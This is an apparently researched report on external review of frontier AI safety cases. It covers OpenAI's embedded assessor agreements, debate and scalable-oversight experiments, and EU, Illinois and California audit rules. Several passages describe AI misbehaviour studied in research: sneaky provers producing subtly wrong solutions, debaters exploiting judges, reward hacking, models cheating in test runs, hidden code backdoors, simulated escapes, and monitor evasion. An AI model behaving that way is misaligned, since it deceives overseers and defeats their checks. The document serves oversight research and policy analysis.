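Transluce will review the scope and quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. It will also read transcripts from earlier training and testing and run some tests of its own. It will have access to models' raw chains of thought and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

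Access to safety case documentation could make this work much more useful. An assessor who sees only a test can judge whether the test is realistic and its scoring sound. An assessor who also sees the safety case can judge whether the test result supports the claim based on it. In the coding model example, the weakness was in the inference from result to claim, not in the number of tests.

Transluce's task does not include reviewing the whole safety case, however. The pilot also will not show what OpenAI does with a bad test result, so Transluce could find that a test is excellent without knowing whether failing it would delay a release. The two organisations intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models.

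Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to have a good explanation for any refusal. This is sensible for a pilot in which neither side knows in advance which records will matter.

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

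The public will learn less, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be the models that matter most for sabotage. The committee could act on a serious finding about such a model, but readers of the public report would not know about the finding.

### METR's proposal and what OpenAI accepted

In October, METR proposed an alignment assessment that would try to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have about as much access to the company's code and infrastructure as staff working on similar problems. This would include model training code and simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

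OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample checkpoints and transcripts, and run experiments to bring out misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which it described as "a broad survey of misalignment". The two have also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled its scope. METR had tried working inside OpenAI that summer in a pilot with Redwood Research. The pilot produced a 61-page report for the company and a broad summary for the public, but the reviewers did not verify OpenAI's fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

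The largest run is a reasonable place to start, because its results are likely to shape OpenAI's most capable models. METR could find a kind of misbehaviour that every monitor missed, and a single well-documented case would be enough to prove that the gap exists. The narrow scope matters much more if METR finds nothing serious. It could then say that it found little wrong with this run, but several broader conclusions would be out of reach:

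- METR could not say how common misalignment is across OpenAI's models, because a smaller run with badly designed rewards might produce worse behaviour.
- It could not say how models behave when employees give them practical work and access to internal systems, since the records come from training and testing.
- It could not put an upper limit on the harm that OpenAI's agents might plausibly do, which was the purpose of the October proposal.

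A safety case for internal use could therefore cite METR's findings as evidence about training, but it would need separate evidence for the later gates.

### Do the terms meet Altman's pledge?

Critics say OpenAI has offered far less than the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots.

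Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, who quotes all three, they said the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

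OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The company disputes their account of why they lost their jobs. Whichever side is right, employees who saw this happen may be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even one OpenAI has approved.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says its rules balance access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to Reuters, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include cooling-off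 periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

The critics are right about the pledge itself. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It did not mention Altman's earlier promise. A first phase can reasonably be smaller than the final programme, but OpenAI has not committed to a date for giving assessors the access Altman described.

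Security is a good reason to screen assessors and keep them on company devices. It may also justify delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors reveal them. Security is a weaker reason to stop an approved assessor from reading safety discussions on a company device in OpenAI's own offices, though confidentiality might still justify excluding some channels, such as those about personnel or unreleased products.

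How much this matters depends on what the assessor is checking. Transluce can judge the quality of a test without reading Slack. An assessor checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would need internal messages much more, because those messages can show who knew about a problem and what those people did, as with the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

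Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's published terms only partly address the last problem. Its findings will go to the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, but Transluce cannot block a release or require OpenAI to fix a bad test.

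## Experiments on dividing long work into parts that can be checked

Apollo and METR cannot read everything at OpenAI, so they must divide the work and combine partial answers. Since 2021, researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on novels, puzzles and short debates rather than on safety cases.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose a safety case holds only if all 40 of its claims are true, and each is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. With 200 such claims, it is about 0.13.

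Dependence between the claims can raise or lower the first figure. If the 40 claims are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 0.99. If no two are ever false at the same time, it is only 0.60. Shared assumptions therefore tend to raise the overall chance, but they also make the 99% for each claim harder to believe. Suppose all 40 claims would be false if someone retrained the model, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. None of the claims can then be more than 90% likely, so a reviewer who checked them one by one and gave each 99% would have made the same mistake on all 40.

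Checking each claim separately also misses how the claims affect one another. Forty claims form 780 pairs, and at ten minutes a pair a reviewer would need 130 hours. If the developer can arrange the claims in five self-contained groups of eight, there are 140 pairs within the groups and 10 pairs of groups, which would take 25 hours to check. This shortcut works only if the groups are self-contained, because the 10 checks between groups replace checks of 640 pairs of claims. In the coding example, the monitor and the engineers' approval might well be in different groups, but the approval depends on the monitor when engineers read only flagged changes. Three or more claims can also interact, and 40 claims form 9,880 groups of three.

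A reviewer can also save time by reading a random sample of the records. If five records in a large set are flawed, a reviewer who reads 10% of the set has a 41% chance of finding at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 45% of the set. Both figures assume that the reviewer picks each record independently and recognises a flaw on sight. If all five flawed records are in one agent's transcript and the reviewer samples whole transcripts, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of finding them. If each record looks harmless and only the five together reveal the problem, the reviewer has to read all five, and a 10% sample of individual records would include them all about once in 100,000 attempts.

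### Summarising a book one piece at a time

In an early test of dividing long work, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A program cut each book into short passages and the model summarised them. It then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the passage or summaries it was written from, so nobody had to read a whole book to judge one. Without this division, each judgement of a full summary would have cost more than 50 times as much.

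To test the result, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they scored well below the summaries people wrote.

The full-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. The whole could therefore disappoint even when the people who checked each part were fairly satisfied. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because no single detail is important enough for a chapter summary. Summaries of an agent's work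 could miss its slow drift away from its instructions for the same reason.

The method did let a reader trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage. A safety case that links each claim to its evidence offers the same benefit. But Wu and colleagues could measure the accumulated error only because some people had read the whole book, and nobody could read all the records of the Hugging Face attack.

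### Letting AI systems argue in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who is less capable than either. The judge would need to check only the point that decides the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. One AI writes the change, and a second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first cites the documentation of a code library, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A person can settle this by looking up which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

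*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, while the judge saw only a question, two possible answers and a debate of at most 900 words. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

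| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers estimate that people who can read the whole story score at least 89%, so the human judges came close after reading about a sixth as many words. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy. This result is a reason to be wary of a polished safety case that nobody has argued against.

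Software marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. An outside reviewer of a safety case usually has no such check and has to rely on the developer to quote its own records accurately.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge already had all the information. Where there was a source text, judges that could read it did better than judges that saw only a debate about it. Much of the gain in the reading experiment therefore probably came from giving the judge more information, which a reviewer can get more directly from access to the records.

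Kenton and colleagues also let the lone adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to a company submitting its own safety case. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also doubted slightly more of the right ones.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models persuaded people who started without a firm view to believe false claims as easily as true ones. But Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with a single error-prone assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it.

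### Training a model to write for its checker

A developer could also train an AI to write arguments that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right, and its solutions became hard for people to check. They then trained a small model to judge solutions and a larger one to convince it. They rewarded the larger model when the small model accepted its correct solutions in a "helpful" role, or its incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role.

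As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful solutions more accurately. The researchers were surprised that solutions made easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check. The clearer model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss they call a "legibility tax". A developer might have to accept a slightly less capable model to get work that its staff can check.

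The same people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately as training went on, because the errors became subtler. So if developers use AI to draft safety cases, a clear, well-organised draft will be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Weaker overseers and stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight weakens as the overseen model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability, a gap at which people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

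| Game | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in Mafia, a party game | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates also assume the most favourable number of steps in a chain where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for the 40 claims. Engels and colleagues warn that in practice the steps may depend on one another, which could make the errors grow or shrink.

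Experiments in 2026 help explain why debate only sometimes works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged the solution. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no real difference.

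The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked its objections rather than just summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Still, a team that hires a critic for a safety case could check both conditions in advance.

Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond that of the first critique. Both AIs in the experiment could already see the whole problem, so replies could add few new facts. The result may therefore not apply to reviews like METR's, in which a follow-up question led Anthropic to investigate its training and correct its report.

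Human judges benefited from debate in a harder test, but they remained unreliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. They set up the experiment so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved by about six points, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by about six, though that drop could be due to chance.

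Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. This supports the practice of DeepMind's six reviewers, who wrote down their doubts separately before discussing them.

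The best arrangement also seems to depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Most of these experiments used debate to judge answers, but debate can also be used to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that such training makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in how it is scored. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

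### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate requires a critic who can find the error and lead the judge to it. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how this can fail with obfuscated arguments, in which every part looks sound but the whole is wrong and nobody can locate the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime and divides the claim into nine parts: no number from 2 to 10 divides it, none from 11 to 20 does, and so on up to 92. The first eight parts are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 times 97. Anyone can find those factors with a calculator, but for a number hundreds of digits long, there may be no known way to find them in a reasonable time. A quick test can still show that the number is not prime. Both debaters then know that one part is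 false but not which one. The critic has to pick a part to challenge, usually picks a true one, and loses.

Something similar could happen with a safety case. Suppose the coding model damages a server during a trial, although all 300 claims in its safety case have passed inspection. If critics had to identify the faulty claim, the safety case would remain accepted. Reviewers need to be free to reject the conclusion because of the damage itself and leave the developer to find out which claim failed.

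Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that gives the critic an easier task. A "prover" splits a claim into parts, and an "estimator" only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and labels its estimate too high or too low. The process repeats on that part until the question is small enough for a person to judge. The prover is rewarded for exposing errors in the estimates, with larger rewards for larger errors.

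In the example with nine parts, an estimator that doesn't know which part is false can give each a one in nine chance of being false. The prover doesn't know either, so it will probably pick a true part, where the estimate was off by only one ninth. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one in 81. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator can maintain that the whole claim is false without knowing which part is false.

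The proof assumes that people judge the final small question correctly, that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies, and that an honest prover can answer every question its own argument raises. It also assumes that an honest argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of published studies support a drug. If the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study becomes at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. In the earlier example of 40 claims that must all be true, ρ is 40, so a 1% doubt about each claim can become a 40% doubt about the whole in the worst case.

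This is a serious limitation for safety cases, which often need every sub-claim to be true. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, that is 1/64 if ρ is 4 but 1/64,000 if ρ is 40. An honest developer with a long chain of necessary claims might earn little more reward than a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method will reject some true arguments, because it cannot tell them from false ones with the same structure. A developer could support important claims with several kinds of evidence, so that no single item is essential.

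The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts at each level, so the method suits arguments that branch into a few parts at a time. Even then, an argument with five branches at each of four levels would have 625 questions at the bottom for a person who checked everything. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the search for methods that avoid checking most of them.

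An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the July 2026 version. Even specialists in checking arguments can miss a flaw in their own short mathematical argument.

### Do diagrams help people find errors?

Safety engineers have drawn their arguments as diagrams for some 30 years, partly because they believe readers follow diagrams better. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) lists better comprehension as the key benefit of GSN diagrams. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems*, four practitioners said the diagrams were easy to understand. These are opinions, and there seems to be no controlled experiment comparing how many errors one group found in a safety case in GSN with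 how many another group found in the same argument in prose.

An experiment on safety-case diagrams would have to separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of the argument's structure. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) presents the elements of a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) argument as structured text, which software can turn into a diagram. If readers of the structured text did as well as readers of the diagram, the benefit would come from labelling the claims and evidence rather than from drawing them.

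In the 2020 study *When Text Simplification Is Not Enough*, people answered questions about dietary supplements using the original text, simplified text or a graph. They were faster with the graph than with the original text, but not significantly faster than with text that a person had simplified. A safety argument is much more complex than simple facts about supplements such as aloe gel, but a developer should probably still try clear writing before assuming that a dense document needs a diagram.

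The most relevant evidence comes from studies of people checking the work of AI agents, and it is discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, people supervised an agent on tasks that included working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent added two items to an online order, but one person believed a log that incorrectly listed three.

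The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart and the most with a summary that compared the result with the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A diagram of a safety argument could mislead reviewers in the same way, since it displays the reasoning prominently and puts the evidence at the bottom.

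In the third study, the researchers tested a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study was too small for precise estimates, but the result is still a reason not to judge a new format by whether reviewers like it or finish sooner.

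### Language models as critics of safety cases

AI might help reviewers more by looking for defeaters, the specific doubts that can break a safety argument. In initial results on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported that language models found doubts experts had already identified and plausible new ones.

A later experiment used safety cases closer in size to real ones. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial systems. The safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control had 317 elements, and the one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage had 506. Human reviewers gave each component of a defeater a 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

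These scores measure how well the AI expressed a doubt. They do not measure how many serious flaws it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in either safety case. A model could score well by raising sensible objections to minor points. Reading 171 objections at half an hour each would also take one person about two weeks.

Easy objections can make a safety case look better tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such objections, which it calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A developer could have a model produce hundreds of weak objections, answer them all and present the total as proof of scrutiny. The paper proposes recording why each objection was included and the reasons for any dismissal. A reviewer could then check a random sample of the dismissals.

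People could also use disagreements between AI reviewers to decide what to check. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that compares several attempts at the same long task and tests competing claims against the source files. If three models reviewed one safety case and reached different conclusions about a test result, a person could check that result first.

### From puzzles to deployment plans

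The people and models in these experiments judged much smaller things than a deployment plan, and the researchers usually knew the right answer.

| Experiment | What the judges assessed | How the researchers scored them |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Two answers to a question about a story | An agreed correct answer |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A solution to a school maths problem | The known answer |
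| Elasky and colleagues | A computer program or the solution to a grid puzzle | Automatic tests or a hidden solution |
| Carro and colleagues | Two statements about a technology | One statement the researchers knew to be true |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | An agent's answer after a short online task | A check by the researchers |

Nobody can look up whether 300 engineers can safely use a model for six months. If nothing goes wrong, the safety case may have been sound or the company may have been lucky, so a reviewer could approve bad safety cases for years without finding out they were bad. The judges in these experiments, by contrast, could have learned their scores the same day.

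The failures in these experiments are probably a better guide to the review of safety cases and deployment plans than the success rates are. If readers miss a wrong total in a short online task, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a plan that takes a week to read. Errors that build up across summaries of a novel should also build up across summaries of agent records. But 88% accuracy on questions about short stories is almost no evidence of how often a reviewer would be right about a safety case.

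Real reviewers have some advantages over the people in these studies. They may know the field, work for months and ask for new tests, while Khan's human judges had a few hundred words of argument to go on. But Khan's debaters had equal access to the story, whereas the developer in an external review can usually see far more than its critic. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic who knows no more than the judge is of little use. Embedded assessors come closer to the equal access under which debate has worked.

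According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and it is too early to rank such oversight methods for agents in practical use. The same caution applies to choosing between diagrams and prose, or between human and AI critics of a safety case.

Researchers could run a more direct experiment by planting flaws in a safety case of realistic size, such as the one for cruise control, including some flaws that appear only when two parts interact. They could then give several teams the same number of hours, have some divide the work and others read the whole case, and record which flaws each team found. The researchers could plant only the flaws they could imagine, but the results would at least concern safety cases. If ten teams each spent as long as DeepMind's reviewers did, the experiment would take about 40 person-months.

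## What European and American law requires developers to show auditors

The reviews of AI companies described so far depended on what the companies chose to publish or share, but the law is starting to require some of this checking. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to justify their safety decisions to a regulator. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will mainly check whether a company follows its own safety plan, and the law does not clearly require anyone outside the company to judge whether the plan is good enough.

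### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

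A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The required contents correspond fairly closely to the four components of a safety case:

| Safety case | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | The versions of the model and their current and expected uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models |
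| Objectives | Criteria for acceptable risk, which the developer sets out in a separate company-wide framework |
| Arguments | A detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, how staff ran and scored the tests, and the limitations of the safeguards |

The developer must define measurable risk tiers for each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model and people may find ways around safeguards. The developer chooses the tiers but must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable.

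The Model Report therefore contains the parts of a safety case, but the Code does not require the developer to link each test result to the claim it supports or to record the doubts that could defeat the argument. A developer could submit hundreds of pages of results with a few pages of justification and leave the AI Office to work out how the results support the justification.

The Code does give the AI Office some raw material to check. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. If a model cheated in 5% of its test runs, five random samples would have only a 23% chance of including one of those runs, so the right to ask for more is important.

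### Outside evaluators and updates

Signatories must normally have independent outsiders test the model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for testers, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

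The evaluators test the model, but the Code does not ask them to review the developer's justification. Under Buhl and colleagues' distinction, they supply evidence for the safety case but do not review all of it. The developer must include any available evaluator reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether the findings influenced its decision.

A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a near miss involving a similar model, and the discovery that a test was misleading. If the developer deliberately changes a released model, it must finish updating the report before the new version goes on the market. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months,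 unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe.

The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, but the AI Office may accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the rest. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. A model that a company uses only internally does not need a Model Report until it is released, although the Code expects lighter testing throughout development. METR's assessment of four companies covered agents used inside those companies, where the reporting requirement is weakest.

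### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could order something close to an independent assessment even though the Code does not routinely require one.

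The AI Office can do this regularly only if it has enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would be covered, and that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If ten developers each sent three reports a year, and each report took about four person-months to review, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case did, ten people could review them all. That seems manageable, though a full Model Report would probably take longer to review than the research paper examined in the DeepMind review.

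### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using models internally.

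From the same date, each company must hire a third party every year to conduct an "independent audit of compliance" with these requirements. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

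The coding model example from the start of this reference shows the difference between compliance and adequacy. Suppose the company's framework says that nobody may use a model internally unless a monitor catches at least 95% of planted harmful actions. A compliance auditor would check that staff tested the right version, that the monitor flagged 194 of 200 planted actions, and that the responsible manager saw the result before approving the model. An auditor of adequacy would ask whether 95% is high enough, and whether actions invented by the company's own engineers resemble what a misaligned model would try. The company could follow its framework and still do badly on both questions.

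Compliance audits also favour companies that promise little. A company that promised 99% and achieved 97% would have deviated from its commitment, while one that promised 80% and achieved 82% would pass. The law limits this problem only slightly, by requiring companies to describe how they incorporate recognised standards and industry best practice.

The audit might also extend to what a company says about catastrophic risk, because it covers the whole section on frameworks, which forbids materially false or misleading statements on the subject. An auditor who discovered that a company had based a public claim of low risk on a test it knew to be worthless could report a violation. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a weak argument made honestly would probably not violate it.

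A compliance audit is still worth having because it checks compliance, which is not the job of any of OpenAI's embedded assessors. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit.

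### California and New York

The Illinois law borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also says that, of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. In California and New York, developers assess their own risks and publish what they did. State officials can act if a developer breaks the rules, but the developer does not have to let an auditor check for violations.

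Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on auditors, and neither would have required developers to commission an audit. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies set their own safety standards and offer voluntary certification of AI models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence.

| Law or bill | Must an outsider check the developer? | Does the check cover compliance or adequacy? |
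|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, by testing the model, with some exceptions | The developer assesses both every year, and the Commission can investigate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mainly compliance |
| California SB 53 | No | No required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No required audit |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No, certification would be voluntary | Adequacy, by the certifier's standards |
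| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | Whatever the audit was commissioned to examine |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a broader move from disclosure to verification. This is accurate for compliance, but an auditor can verify every statement in a framework and still learn little about whether following it makes a model safe.

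In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### How OpenAI turns these duties into documents

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. It names the California and EU rules. Illinois had not yet enacted its law.

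The same document serves as OpenAI's required safety framework in California and as the public summary of a fuller framework in the EU. OpenAI records the results for each model in a Model Report, which it treats as equivalent to California's transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. OpenAI still bases its internal decisions on the older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor would therefore need to establish which document governed a decision before asking whether staff had followed it.

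The new framework sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. The top tier for hacking is almost the same as the "Critical" level that GPT-6 Astra reached under the Preparedness Framework. The second tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of their written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

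Comparing this document with the Code turns up three differences that a reviewer should pursue:

- The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public framework has none, and the company argues that monitoring after release may deal with this danger better than testing beforehand.
- The Code makes outside evaluation the normal rule. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts.
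- The Code excuses a developer from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's exception mentions only capabilities, and applies if they have not "materially" changed. Under that wording, a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable might not need an update.

OpenAI may still be complying with the Code, because the AI Office receives the full framework, which might include the tiers missing from the public summary. OpenAI also says in the framework that its staff will write a full justification for accepting a model's risk, along with the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public does not see this justification, so outside readers cannot check it.

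### What the laws leave to auditors and companies

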